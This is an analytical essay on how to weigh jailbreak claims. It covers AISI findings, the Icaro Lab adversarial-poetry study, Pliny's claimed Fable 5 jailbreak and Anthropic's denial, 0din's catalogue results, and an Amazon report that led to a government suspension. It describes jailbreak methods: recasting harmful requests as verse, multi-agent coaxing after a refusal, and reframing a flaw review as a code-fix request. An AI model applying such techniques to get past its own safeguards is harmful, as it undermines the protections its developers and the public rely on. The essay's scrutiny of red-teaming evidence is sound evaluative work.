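AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Davies (2025), a member of AISI's red team, said the same in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* and added that the team had found and reported attacks on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Fable 5 may be an exception under Anthropic's definition, but AISI's published result for it was only interim. The base rate of success for expert teams is therefore close to 100 per cent.

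Given that base rate, a report that somebody has jailbroken a new model should hardly change anyone's mind. A reader who already thought this 95 per cent likely can become at most five percentage points more confident. We would learn more if a skilled team had months of full access to a model and failed to jailbreak it. A claimed success is informative only if it includes details that the base rate doesn't already imply, such as how long the jailbreak took, how much skill and inside knowledge it required, or which restricted subjects it got the model to discuss.

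The time needed to find a universal jailbreak has risen, at least for some models. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, measuring how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. The first took about ten minutes, using a public attack that the team already knew. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. The comparison covers only two models, and Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". If the testers also became more skilled in those six months, the second model's advantage was larger than the difference in times.

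Davies attributes the improvement to companies' deliberate work on safeguards, because models have not become much harder to break just by becoming more capable. In data from a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). A company that says its new model is safer because it is more intelligent should therefore provide separate evidence that it is safer.

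Companies concentrate their strongest safeguards on a few subjects, so a model can be hard to jailbreak on those subjects and easy on others. Davies gives the example of a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. A company's report of strong protection on launch day can therefore be true even if a stranger posts a real offensive answer an hour later. Anyone assessing such a post should first check whether the answer is on a subject that the strongest safeguards cover. The same applies to the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator's claim to have broken Fable 5, which Anthropic denied.

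The time needed to break a model also varies between companies. Davies said, without naming companies, that AISI broke some developers' latest models in about 30 minutes and others in about five hours. Models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

AISI warned against using its published times to rank the companies, which were six hours for GPT-5.5 and more than two days without full success for Fable 5. Its staff had to adapt their methods to long agentic tasks while testing Fable 5 in a compressed period, so they spent some of that time building tools instead of trying to defeat safeguards.

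## The poetry study: hand-written prompts and withheld data

In November 2025 a team from Icaro Lab announced a universal jailbreak that took one message and no technical skill. The attacker only had to write the harmful request as a poem. Icaro Lab is a joint project of Sapienza University of Rome and DexAI, which the news service MLex describes as an AI safety evaluation company. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments, and the weaker one got most of the publicity.

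In the weaker experiment, the team wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each a short scene that ended with one explicit instruction. Eight asked for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, six with hacking, three with manipulating people and three with letting an AI system escape control. The team sent every poem once to each of 25 models from nine companies and counted 62 per cent of the answers as unsafe.

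For the other experiment, the team took 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, with 100 requests in each of 12 categories. They had DeepSeek R1 rewrite the requests as verse, using one fixed set of instructions, and then gave the 25 models each request in both forms. The models gave unsafe answers to 8.08 per cent of the requests in prose and 43.07 per cent in verse.

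| Model | 20 hand-written poems | 1,200 requests in verse | Same requests in prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 66.7% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 90% | 55.4% | 2.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50% | 8.9% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 6.1% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| Average of all 25 | 62% | 43.1% | 8.1% |

The "up to 18 times higher" success rate in the abstract comes from Qwen3-Max alone, and the average increase in verse was about fivefold. The team also uses "universal" loosely, for an attack that has some success against every company's models without being adapted to them. On GPT-5 and the three Claude models, fewer than one in ten requests in verse succeeded, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused slightly more often in verse than in prose. For those models, the attack wouldn't meet Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak.

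### Who judged the answers

Three open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, labelled each answer safe or unsafe by majority vote, and people reviewed disputed cases. All three were also among the 25 models tested, so each helped grade its own answers, though the other two could outvote it.

To check the judges, five people gave 2,100 labels to 600 answers. Bisconti and colleagues report "strong agreement" between these people and the judges but give no figure for it. The 600 answers are about 1 per cent of the 60,000 from the larger experiment, although the introduction gives the share as 5 per cent. The introduction also lists two of the three judges as "placeholder". Careless drafting doesn't make the data wrong, but the team withheld the data, so readers have little besides the paper to judge the results by.

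Under the labelling rules, "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request" counted as unsafe. As in the Scots Gaelic study, an answer could count as a success without containing anything useful. The paper's two examples of unsafe answers are only opening lines, and the Gaelic example misled people in the same way. The team doesn't report that a weapons specialist checked any of the answers, so the study is not evidence of uplift.

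### How the team chose the 20 poems

The main question about the 62 per cent figure is how many poems the team wrote. The caption above the results reads "Top 20 manually curated jailbreak prompts", which suggests there were others. Federico Pierucci, one of the researchers, said in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that the team had written the first 20 itself and that these were the most effective. He was comparing them with the machine-written verse, so he may have meant that the team wrote only 20.

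The caption may also be a mistake. The sequel, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), uses 40 hand-written stories. It labels one set of results as covering all 40 and another as covering the "top 10 performing prompts". Both sets have the same overall rate of 71 per cent, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

If the team discarded poems that failed, the 62 per cent results from selective reporting. Suppose it had written 40 poems, and the better half succeeded 62 per cent of the time and the worse half 24 per cent. The average for all 40 would have been 43 per cent, the same as for the machine-written verse. Nobody outside the lab can tell whether something like this happened.

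It also matters whether the team tried drafts on the models it later tested. Bisconti and colleagues say they wrote the poems independently of any model and didn't adapt them to one. That is reassuring, but it doesn't quite rule out trying a draft on several models and keeping it if it worked. If they did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, its 100 per cent score would partly reflect the choice of poems, and only the models they hadn't used while writing would provide a fair test. They could have settled both questions by stating how many drafts they wrote, how they picked the final 20 and which models they tried drafts on.

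The hand-written poems also lack a baseline. The team planned to compare each poem with the same request in prose, but the paper gives no prose results for these 20. One of the two most successful poems, at 84 per cent, was about cracking passwords, which ordinary security courses teach. Some models might have answered a prose question about it.

None of these doubts affects the existence claim. If the labels are right, the team has 20 poems that each got an unsafe answer from at least six of the 25 models.

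### Why 25 models don't make 500 independent tests

Testing 20 poems on 25 models gives 500 answers. If these were independent tests, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the 62 per cent success rate would be about four points either way. The real interval is wider because all the answers came from the same 20 poems, and success depended heavily on the poem, from 24 per cent for one about psychological abuse to 84 per cent for two about hacking. Treating repeated measurements of the same few things as separate evidence is called pseudo-replication, as when a biologist weighs 20 mice 25 times each and reports a sample of 500.

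A fairer calculation uses one number per poem, its average across the models. The 20 averages have a standard deviation of about 17 points, which gives an interval from 54 to 70 per cent, nearly twice as wide. Adding more models would narrow the interval only slightly, because most of the uncertainty is about how well another poem would do. The interval also assumes that the 20 poems are typical of those the team could have written, which is doubtful if the team kept only the best.

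Pseudo-replication also multiplies mistakes, since a single poem making a request that no model had good reason to refuse could add 25 successes to the total. The models aren't fully independent either, because three are versions of Gemini 2.5 and five come from OpenAI. Testing 25 models does support the separate claim that the weakness isn't confined to one company.

### Why the converted requests are better evidence

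Most of these problems disappear in the larger experiment. MLCommons had chosen the 1,200 requests for another purpose, and the team dropped only those whose meaning had drifted into another category, fewer than 1 per cent. The team sent the prose and verse versions of each request to the same models, once each, and used the same judges for both. Verse therefore got no extra attempts. A request that broke no policy would tend to raise the success rates of both versions, so it couldn't easily create a gap between them.

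With this many requests, chance can't explain a rise from 8 to 43 per cent. Judges' errors could explain some of it if the judges misjudged answers to poems more often. But to explain all of it, the judges would have had to wrongly flag about 38 per cent of the safe answers to verse, which the human checkers should have noticed.

The cause of the rise is less certain. Bisconti and colleagues say they were testing whether "poetic framing alone" was responsible, but the converted requests also differed from the originals in other ways. R1 reworded them all, usually with metaphors, and used five of the hand-written poems as models of style. A third version, in which R1 reworded each request in plain prose, would have helped separate the effect of verse from that of rewriting. The team also checked only that each poem stayed in its original category of harm, so a poem could pass and still ask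 for something milder than the original.

The paper's comparison with other jailbreaks is weak. In MLCommons' own tests, a set of established jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers from 20 to 40 per cent. The team contrasts this doubling with the fivefold increase from verse, although it admits that the two tests aren't directly comparable. The final rates are nearly the same, at 40 per cent for the established jailbreaks and 43 per cent for verse, and verse looks more powerful mainly because the team's prose baseline was lower.

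### What outsiders could check without the poems

The paper prints only one poem, a harmless one about baking a cake. The team withheld the rest, and the models' answers, as too dangerous to release. In the sequel, Bisconti and colleagues offer other researchers access to further material from that study case by case, "solely at our discretion". The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, on Schneier on Security, that the team should release its data.

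Withholding the eight poems about weapons seems reasonable, since they had worked on models the public was using. The case for withholding the 1,200 converted requests is weaker, because anyone can ask a model to turn a request into verse. Farrant (2025) reports in the Euronews article *Poetry can trick AI chatbots into ignoring safety rules, new research shows* that the team itself said the poems would be easy to imitate. If so, withholding them gave the public little protection.

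Outsiders could test the general claim by turning benchmark requests into verse themselves and sending the models both the originals and the poems. About half of the 25 models have downloadable weights, so the versions the team tested should remain available. But a lower success rate wouldn't refute the study, because the team could reply that its verse was better. Outsiders also can't check the 62 per cent figure without the 20 poems.

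A trusted third party, such as a government institute or another university, could have checked nearly everything under a confidentiality agreement. It could have run the same poems on the same models, added prose versions, asked specialists to read the complete answers, and looked through dated drafts to see how many poems the team had discarded. The team offered its full dataset to the companies before publication, but companies whose models failed the test would not have been neutral judges. Farrant reported that only Anthropic had responded, to say that it was reviewing the study.

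### How the press reported the study

Farrant led with the 62 per cent figure and said that it came from 20 poems and 25 systems, so a careful reader could see how small the sample was. The article left out the larger experiment's 1,200 converted requests and their baseline, but it attributed that experiment's categories of hate speech, sexual content and suicide instructions to the 20 poems. Farrant quoted no outside expert.

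Two weeks later, DW reported the number of prompts in both experiments but gave no success rate for either, saying only that it was "surprisingly high". It quoted only Pierucci.

The Irish Times' *Fooling AI with poetry* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, didn't give a success rate or the number of prompts. It said that poetic language had tricked 31 systems, but the poetry study covered 25. The lab's next benchmark covered 31, but none of its five styles was poetry. Unlike the other two, this article quoted both a company, Anthropic, and an outside expert, Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University, who also runs the security firm Gray Swan. Both spoke about safeguards in general.

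None of the three mentioned the rise from 8 to 43 per cent, the study's best-supported result. The Week repeated the less well-supported figure of 62 per cent under the headline *Poems can force AI to reveal how to make nuclear weapons*, although the two poems on nuclear subjects had below-average success rates of 56 and 40 per cent. The 62 per cent figure also appears in an AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Chatbots Bypassed by Poetic Jailbreaks, Generating Harmful Content* (2025).

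### Criticism and later studies

The harshest critic, the technology writer David Gerard, dismissed the paper as marketing. A reader summarised the complaint in a comment on Schneier on Security, noting that most of the authors were affiliated with DexAI. A firm that evaluates AI safety benefits from a finding that existing safeguards are poor. That is a good reason to ask about discarded drafts, but it can't account for the gap between verse and prose. Gerard also objected that people already knew every model could be jailbroken. This is a fair response to the claim that models can be jailbroken, but it doesn't address how much difference the verse made.

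No independent team seems to have published a re-run of the 20 poems. Most of the closest follow-ups come from Icaro Lab itself. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote AILuminate requests in styles such as theological debate and bureaucratic jargon. Across 31 models, most of which the poetry study had not tested, the success rate rose from 3.84 per cent for the original requests to about 55 per cent for the rewritten ones. The rewritten requests succeeded 9.2 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 30.2 per cent on GPT-5.4 and 73.2 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

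This study is what Simmons and colleagues would call a conceptual replication. The same lab ran it with similar judges, so any fault in the judging could recur. Unlike the poetry paper, it includes the judges' instructions, which tell them to mark an answer unsafe when uncertain. The judges see the answer but not the request. A rambling literary analysis leaves more room for uncertainty than a plain refusal does, so marking uncertain answers unsafe probably inflates the rates for rewritten requests more than the rate for the originals.

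*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, a paper from May 2026, examined why the adversarial poems worked. It separated features such as sound, vocabulary and structure, and found that no single poetic device was necessary or sufficient for success. Together with the results for other styles, this suggests that the models' refusal training worked poorly on unfamiliar writing in general, including verse.

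That weakness may already be smaller in some newer models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 resisted almost all attacks that only disguise a request, but attacks that adapt to the model's replies still worked. An independent test of the original poems would have to use the older models, and companies eventually withdraw models that run only on company servers.

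## Pliny the Liberator's screenshots of Fable 5 and Anthropic's denial

On June 10, 2026, a day after Anthropic launched Fable 5, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced on X that the model had been "LIBERATED". Pliny posted screenshots of answers but no success rate, whereas Icaro Lab had published success rates and withheld the models' answers.

According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have got around Fable 5's safety layer by using several AI agents together, and to have obtained useful information on hacking, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny supported the claim with several screenshots and also released what was allegedly the model's system prompt (its standing instructions).

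At its most modest, the claim is that Fable 5 gave at least one answer that its safeguards should have blocked. This was already likely to be true before Pliny posted anything, because AISI had needed only a few hours to get the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, and Anthropic had published that result on launch day. But "liberated" suggests that the safeguards had stopped working in general, which a handful of screenshots can't show.

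### What the screenshots could establish

Because Fable 5 could fall back to Opus 4.8, even a genuine screenshot is poor evidence of which model answered. Anthropic's apps displayed a notice after each switch, but a user could crop it out, deliberately or by accident.

Pliny's agents may have reached Fable 5 through code instead of the apps. If so, the data returned with each answer would have recorded any fallback, and Pliny could have published that data. It is as easy to edit as a screenshot, but Anthropic could have checked it against its own records.

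The screenshots also didn't show how many attempts Pliny's agents had made, so nobody could tell from them whether ordinary users could now reliably get forbidden answers.

A partial screenshot can mislead in either direction. The Scots Gaelic replies looked compliant in their opening lines but contained nothing useful. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports the opposite problem with Fable 5.1. A researcher read a sample of its answers that five AI judges had unanimously rated harmful. Roughly a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, then typically supplied what the user had asked for. A screenshot of only the first paragraph would have made those jailbreaks look like refusals.

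The alleged system prompt is even weaker evidence. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* noted on June 16 that Anthropic had not confirmed the text was genuine or complete, and that unofficial copies can be outdated, altered or mixed with text from other products. Even a perfect copy would reveal little about the safeguards. Anthropic wrote in July that it doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing its system prompt, and that it publishes these prompts itself.

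### Anthropic's reply

An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that Pliny's post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. In SecurityWeek's paraphrase, a true jailbreak would have to both bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities, such as developing biological weapons or carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks.

Anthropic examined Pliny's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public and offered no meaningful uplift. Pliny's approach relied on coaxing the model to continue after it had refused, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. Anthropic's strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model, so overcoming a refusal doesn't disable them. The company also reviewed recent usage more widely and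 found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

Some of these points could be right and others wrong, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

### Which model wrote the answers

The statement that some answers came from another model is plausible for two reasons. First, if Pliny or one of the agents was using Anthropic's apps, any hacking request that the classifiers caught would have fallen back to Opus 4.8. Second, HEAL Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Jailbroken to Generate Stack Exploits*, a repost of a Cyber Security News article, reported that Pliny's method used a jailbroken copy of Opus in the background.

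Later measurements make Opus a likely source for the hacking material. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface*, two automated attacks got harmful answers to cybersecurity requests in 9.24 per cent of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.28 per cent of attempts on Fable 5 (four answers). At those rates, if somebody sent the same hacking requests to both models, a harmful answer would be about 33 times as likely to have come from Opus. The study didn't use Pliny's prompts, and AI judges scored the answers, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

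When several models work together, it may be unclear which one produced the answer. For example, Fable 5 might supply harmless fragments that Opus assembles into something harmful. Anthropic had a sensible rule for this in its bounty with Gray Swan. Participants could use other models as long as the model under test did "all of the key intellectual work". Applying that rule to Pliny's screenshots would require the full record of what each agent did, which Pliny didn't publish.

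Anthropic also gave little detail. It attributed "some outputs" to Opus 4.8, which could mean one screenshot or nearly all of them, and it didn't identify them or explain how it knew. A harmful answer from Opus 4.8 would still be a failure of an Anthropic model, though it would be little evidence of the added risk of releasing Fable 5.

### Whether the classifiers failed

Anthropic is right that the model's refusals and the classifiers are separate defences, but how much this helps its case depends on the subject. The system card lists the subjects that Anthropic's new classifiers cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of competing frontier models. Psychological manipulation is not on the list, so an answer about it reveals nothing about those classifiers. The model's refusals matter more on that subject because the new classifiers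 don't cover it. A user who talks Fable 5 out of refusing a request about manipulation has therefore defeated one of its main protections.

Hacking is on the list. If Fable 5 did write any of the hacking answers, the classifiers either judged the exchange acceptable or missed it. Only the content of the exchange can show which happened, and the fact that the classifiers are separate from the model doesn't help to decide.

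HEAL Security says the hacking screenshot explained how to exploit a long-known type of flaw in a deliberately vulnerable program with the usual protections switched off. Security courses teach much the same exercise, which supports Anthropic's statement that the information was public. But in its published categories, Anthropic classes widely taught security practices as benign and exploit development as something Fable 5 should block for now. A worked exercise in exploiting a practice program could fall under either category.

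The wider results of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface* suggest that Pliny's announcement and Anthropic's reply were each partly right, though neither described how much Fable 5's defences varied by subject. With the same two attacks, Fable 5 produced no confirmed harmful answers to requests for exploit development, but did so in 21.7 per cent of attempts to get misinformation. Across all the attacks and subjects tested, at least four of the five judges confirmed 620 harmful answers. People could evidently get past Fable 5's refusals on many subjects, but its defences against hacking requests almost always held.

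### A review without published evidence

Anthropic published no evidence to support its review of usage. SecurityWeek's account doesn't include the number of conversations examined, the search method, or what the reviewers would have counted as genuinely dangerous. The review also can't have covered much usage, because the model had been public for only a few days.

Anthropic was at least able to carry out such a review. It explained in its June 12 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days, partly to research jailbreaks. But finding nothing is reassuring only if the review would probably have found any dangerous conversations that existed. If the reviewers relied on the same classifiers an attacker had already evaded, they would tend to miss the same conversations. Even a review with an independent 50% chance of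 spotting each of three dangerous conversations would miss all three one time in eight.

The June 12 statement also used a different baseline. Anthropic wrote that the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it were either benign or minor findings with no "Mythos-specific uplift", meaning no help that depended on the abilities of its most powerful class of model. In its reply to SecurityWeek, Anthropic made the comparison with public sources. An answer could offer no Mythos-specific uplift, because a weaker AI model might provide the same help, and still be hard to find with a search engine. Anthropic should have stated which comparison it had made for each of Pliny's examples.

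### What Anthropic had called a jailbreak before

Anthropic's denial set a higher bar for what counts as a jailbreak than the company's own definitions. Its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (August 2024) defines a jailbreak as a method of circumventing a system's safety measures and ethical guidelines to get responses it would typically restrict, and the definition does not require serious harm.

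The system card, which Anthropic had published a day before Pliny's post, was just as broad. It covers jailbreaks that unlock a single task as well as universal ones, and it includes "multi-agent pipelines", which is close to what Pliny described. On June 30, Anthropic defined jailbreaks as "techniques that bypass a model's safeguards" and counted the model's training to refuse among its defences. Under these definitions, even a harmless answer from Fable 5 would count as a jailbreak if the safeguards should have blocked the request.

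Pliny claimed that a safeguard had failed, and Anthropic replied by denying that the failure was severe. It could have said that Pliny had shown a minor jailbreak at most, which would have been consistent with its earlier documents and easier to defend. The inconsistency may come partly from SecurityWeek, which paraphrased the reply, so "true jailbreaks" may not be Anthropic's phrase. Pliny had also worded the claim in a way that invited an answer about severity.

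Anthropic changed its wording again in the system card for its next model, Fable 5.1, where it reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". At Fable 5's launch, it had reported that a bounty produced no universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak need not be critical, so readers can't use these two statements to compare the models.

### What each side stood to gain

Pliny is known for jailbreaking AI models, and a claim made the day after a launch gets more attention than a careful report a month later. In the June 10 post, Pliny also called the launch one of the most disappointing ever and complained that it prevented legitimate researchers from contributing. Screenshots that made the restrictions look both annoying and useless would support that complaint.

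Anthropic had just told customers and governments that its safeguards made Fable 5 safe enough for general release, so it had an interest in a definition of "jailbreak" under which nobody had yet broken those safeguards.

The company's bounty rules may also encourage people to publish weak evidence. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the programme pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful questions about biology. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it, so the jailbreaks that Anthropic has examined most carefully may stay secret. Somebody with a few narrow successes in hacking or chemistry would earn nothing from this programme but could attract an audience on X. At the end of June, the company announced another programme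 for potential hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5, where people can submit narrower findings.

Pliny doesn't seem to have published a detailed answer to the denial, and nobody independent seems to have checked the screenshots. A trusted third party could have checked them fairly easily. Pliny had the prompts and presumably the full conversations, and under its retention policy Anthropic should have had matching records for about a month. Someone with access to both could have established which model wrote each answer and how many attempts it took, then asked specialists whether the content was useful.

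### 0din's eleven jailbreaks

On June 16, four days after the US government's order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, the security firm 0din published *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026). It reported that eleven jailbreaks from the firm's existing catalogue had worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The corresponding figures for two earlier Anthropic models were 130 for Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8.

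Hall's post looks more systematic than a set of screenshots, but it discloses less about any individual result. It contains no full or partial prompts or answers. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, the number of attempts, or the requests used, say who or what judged the answers, or define "worked". Without the size of the catalogue, readers can't calculate a success rate from the eleven reported successes. All eleven could also be judging errors. If the catalogue held 550 jailbreaks that all failed, and the judge wrongly passed 2 per cent of the answers, there would be eleven false successes.

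The fallback may have caused errors here too. Hall doesn't explain how 0din confirmed that Fable 5 had written the answers. If 0din tested through a service with automatic fallback, blocked requests would have gone to Opus 4.8, on which 91 of the firm's jailbreaks had worked.

Hall calls eleven "a floor" because the suspension cut testing short. But in the same post, Hall describes running every new model through the "entire catalog" at launch, and finishing that run on Fable 5 before access ended. If the run was complete, eleven is the full count for the catalogue, and only new techniques could raise it. If it was incomplete, the drop from 91 to eleven partly reflects less testing, and Hall can't fairly cite it as evidence that Anthropic's models are improving.

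Even a complete run would not show what caused the drop. The catalogue consists of known jailbreaks, and 0din's programme rewards researchers for responsible disclosure, so Anthropic may have learned of many of these techniques and trained its safeguards against them. That would be a real improvement, but it would be little evidence of how the safeguards would handle a technique Anthropic had never seen.

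Hall's post promotes a scanner that 0din sells for testing models against known attacks. But Hall also calls eleven "a genuinely low number" and praises Anthropic for it, which suggests the post isn't meant only to frighten customers. Hall is less careful about the suspension, attributing it to Pliny's jailbreak. Anthropic says the government's order stemmed from a report by Amazon researchers.

### How the press reported the dispute

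Bruce Schneier, the most prominent sceptic of the poetry study, accepted Pliny's claim without reservation. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), published on Schneier on Security around June 23, he wrote that Fable 5 had guardrails to stop people using it for cyberattacks, but "that restriction was bypassed within days". The post is a few lines long and doesn't mention Anthropic's denial, which had been public for at least a week. Schneier had called on Icaro Lab to release its data, but Pliny had provided far less information about testing than Icaro Lab did.

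HEAL Security's headline, "Jailbroken to Generate Stack Exploits", suggests that Fable 5 produced working attacks, but the article describes guidance for a practice program. The article relies on Pliny's post and screenshots, mentions the help from Opus, and notes near the end that Anthropic had not yet responded. It also says the fallback happens "silently" in the same sentence that says the user is notified. This mistake is important because the dispute is partly about which model answered.

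Less prominent outlets did better. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* treated the jailbreak as a claim throughout, including in the headline. VPN Central used "claims" and "alleged" in its headline, distinguished bypassing a refusal from bypassing a classifier, and listed what Anthropic had and had not confirmed.

VPN Central took Anthropic's side of the story from SecurityWeek, whose reporting was the most useful because it put the claim to Anthropic and set out the company's reply point by point. But SecurityWeek also wrote in its opening sentence that the denial was "underscoring the robustness" of Anthropic's classifiers, which a company's denial can't do. The article quotes no outside expert and doesn't point out that Anthropic had supplied no data from its review. It also doesn't report whether anyone asked Anthropic which screenshots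 came from another model and how the company could tell.

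## The Amazon report and the suspension of Fable 5

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the jailbreak report that led to Fable 5's suspension came from researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. Amazon also sells access to Claude through its cloud service and was among the first members of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations its Mythos models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Amazon's report was outside research, because Anthropic didn't do it, but it was very different from a lone researcher's post. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, could take the finding straight to the Treasury Secretary.

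Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic's new model failed, so it probably did not invent a flaw. It also had a reason to help the government, since public bodies buy its cloud services.

### Three days from launch to shutdown

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public. It gives Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. |
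| June 11 | Amazon tells senior officials about its researchers' report. |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic suspends both for everyone. |
| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls. |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide. |

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. A complete shutdown seems to have been the goal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Commerce Secretary Lutnick that the order meant the model couldn't stay available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi quotes this exchange from a Wall Street Journal report.

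The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration had spent hours early on June 12 trying to get the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic says it gave no specific details either. Willison, who was running a script to detect the shutdown, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

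It is also unclear why Amazon was testing the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on it. Herrera and Nolan's sources said that Amazon told Anthropic first, and that Jassy brought up the finding during a call with officials that had been arranged to discuss something else. If officials did ask Amazon to look for a way past the safeguards, they should have expected it to find one, since AISI's testers have found one in every system they have tested.

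Axios also reported that at least five other companies called officials on June 11 and 12. CNAS later wrote that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model, but nobody seems to have published what those companies found. The other companies that called may each have had their own findings, or they may all have been passing on Amazon's.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Neither Amazon nor the government seems to have published the report. The fullest description comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who read the report at Anthropic's request. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when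 the researchers asked it to fix the code instead. The researchers then turned the output into scripts for testing the fixes, which took several manual steps.

Anthropic describes the result a little differently, saying that the model identified a number of software flaws and in one case produced code showing how to exploit one. Moussouris's test scripts and the code Anthropic describes may be the same thing, because an obvious way to test a repair is to try the attack it should prevent. A model also has to find a flaw before repairing it, so the same answer can help a defender or an attacker.

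Using known and planted flaws let the researchers check whether the model's answers were right, which many jailbreak studies fail to do. But it was a poor way to measure the danger, because the known flaws may have been in the models' training data, and planted flaws may be easier to find than ones programmers have overlooked for years.

### Eight models and one demonstration

After the suspension, Anthropic ran the report's tasks on other models. It found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It also tested whether eight models (five of its own, two of OpenAI's, and Kimi) could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. All eight did, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

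Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious stake in the result. It doesn't say how many attempts each model got, or whether its testers told the models where to look. But Amazon and the government both had the report and could have checked the comparison, and neither seems to have published a different result.

A comparison with other models is the right way to test for uplift. For any one task,

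uplift = chance of success with the jailbroken model − chance of success with the best alternative

For the exploit demonstration, both chances were apparently close to 1, so jailbreaking Fable 5 would have given an attacker almost no uplift.

Fable 5 refused one request and then gave much the same help in response to another. By Anthropic's definition that is a jailbreak, even if every other model gives the same answer freely. The comparison with other models matters for deciding how worried to be and how drastically to respond, but not for deciding whether the researchers got past a safeguard.

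Anthropic took some time to make this distinction. According to Axios, its representatives argued during the June 12 talks that the finding didn't demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By June 30, the company had written that Amazon had found "a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards", but that the method only gave access to routine defensive work that the safeguards blocked out of caution. The later account is more accurate, and Anthropic might have had an easier time with officials if it had given that account first.

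The comparison is also weaker evidence about severity than eight out of eight suggests. All eight models did the same task, so the result is convincing evidence about that task but almost none about harder ones. Testing more models doesn't help, just as testing 25 models didn't turn Icaro Lab's 20 poems into 500 independent tests. A task easy enough for Haiku 4.5 can't show whether the same jailbreak would also unlock the abilities that only Mythos has.

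Someone could therefore accept all of Anthropic's results and still worry about the jailbreak. Thezvi, who thinks the report was harmless, explains the opposing view well by saying that if a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, what matters is that it got out. One official told Axios that the government didn't regard other models as national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level. Anthropic agrees that the difference is large, saying that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

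Thezvi also proposed a test that could settle the question. Testers would take real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found an exploitable flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had missed. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would attack the software using Fable 5 and Amazon's method, while others tried with the two weaker models. If the attacker using Fable 5 did clearly better, that would show the jailbreak provides real uplift. In its June 30 post, Anthropic didn't report such a test and said only that the reported technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities.

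### A trusted partner and a dismissive company

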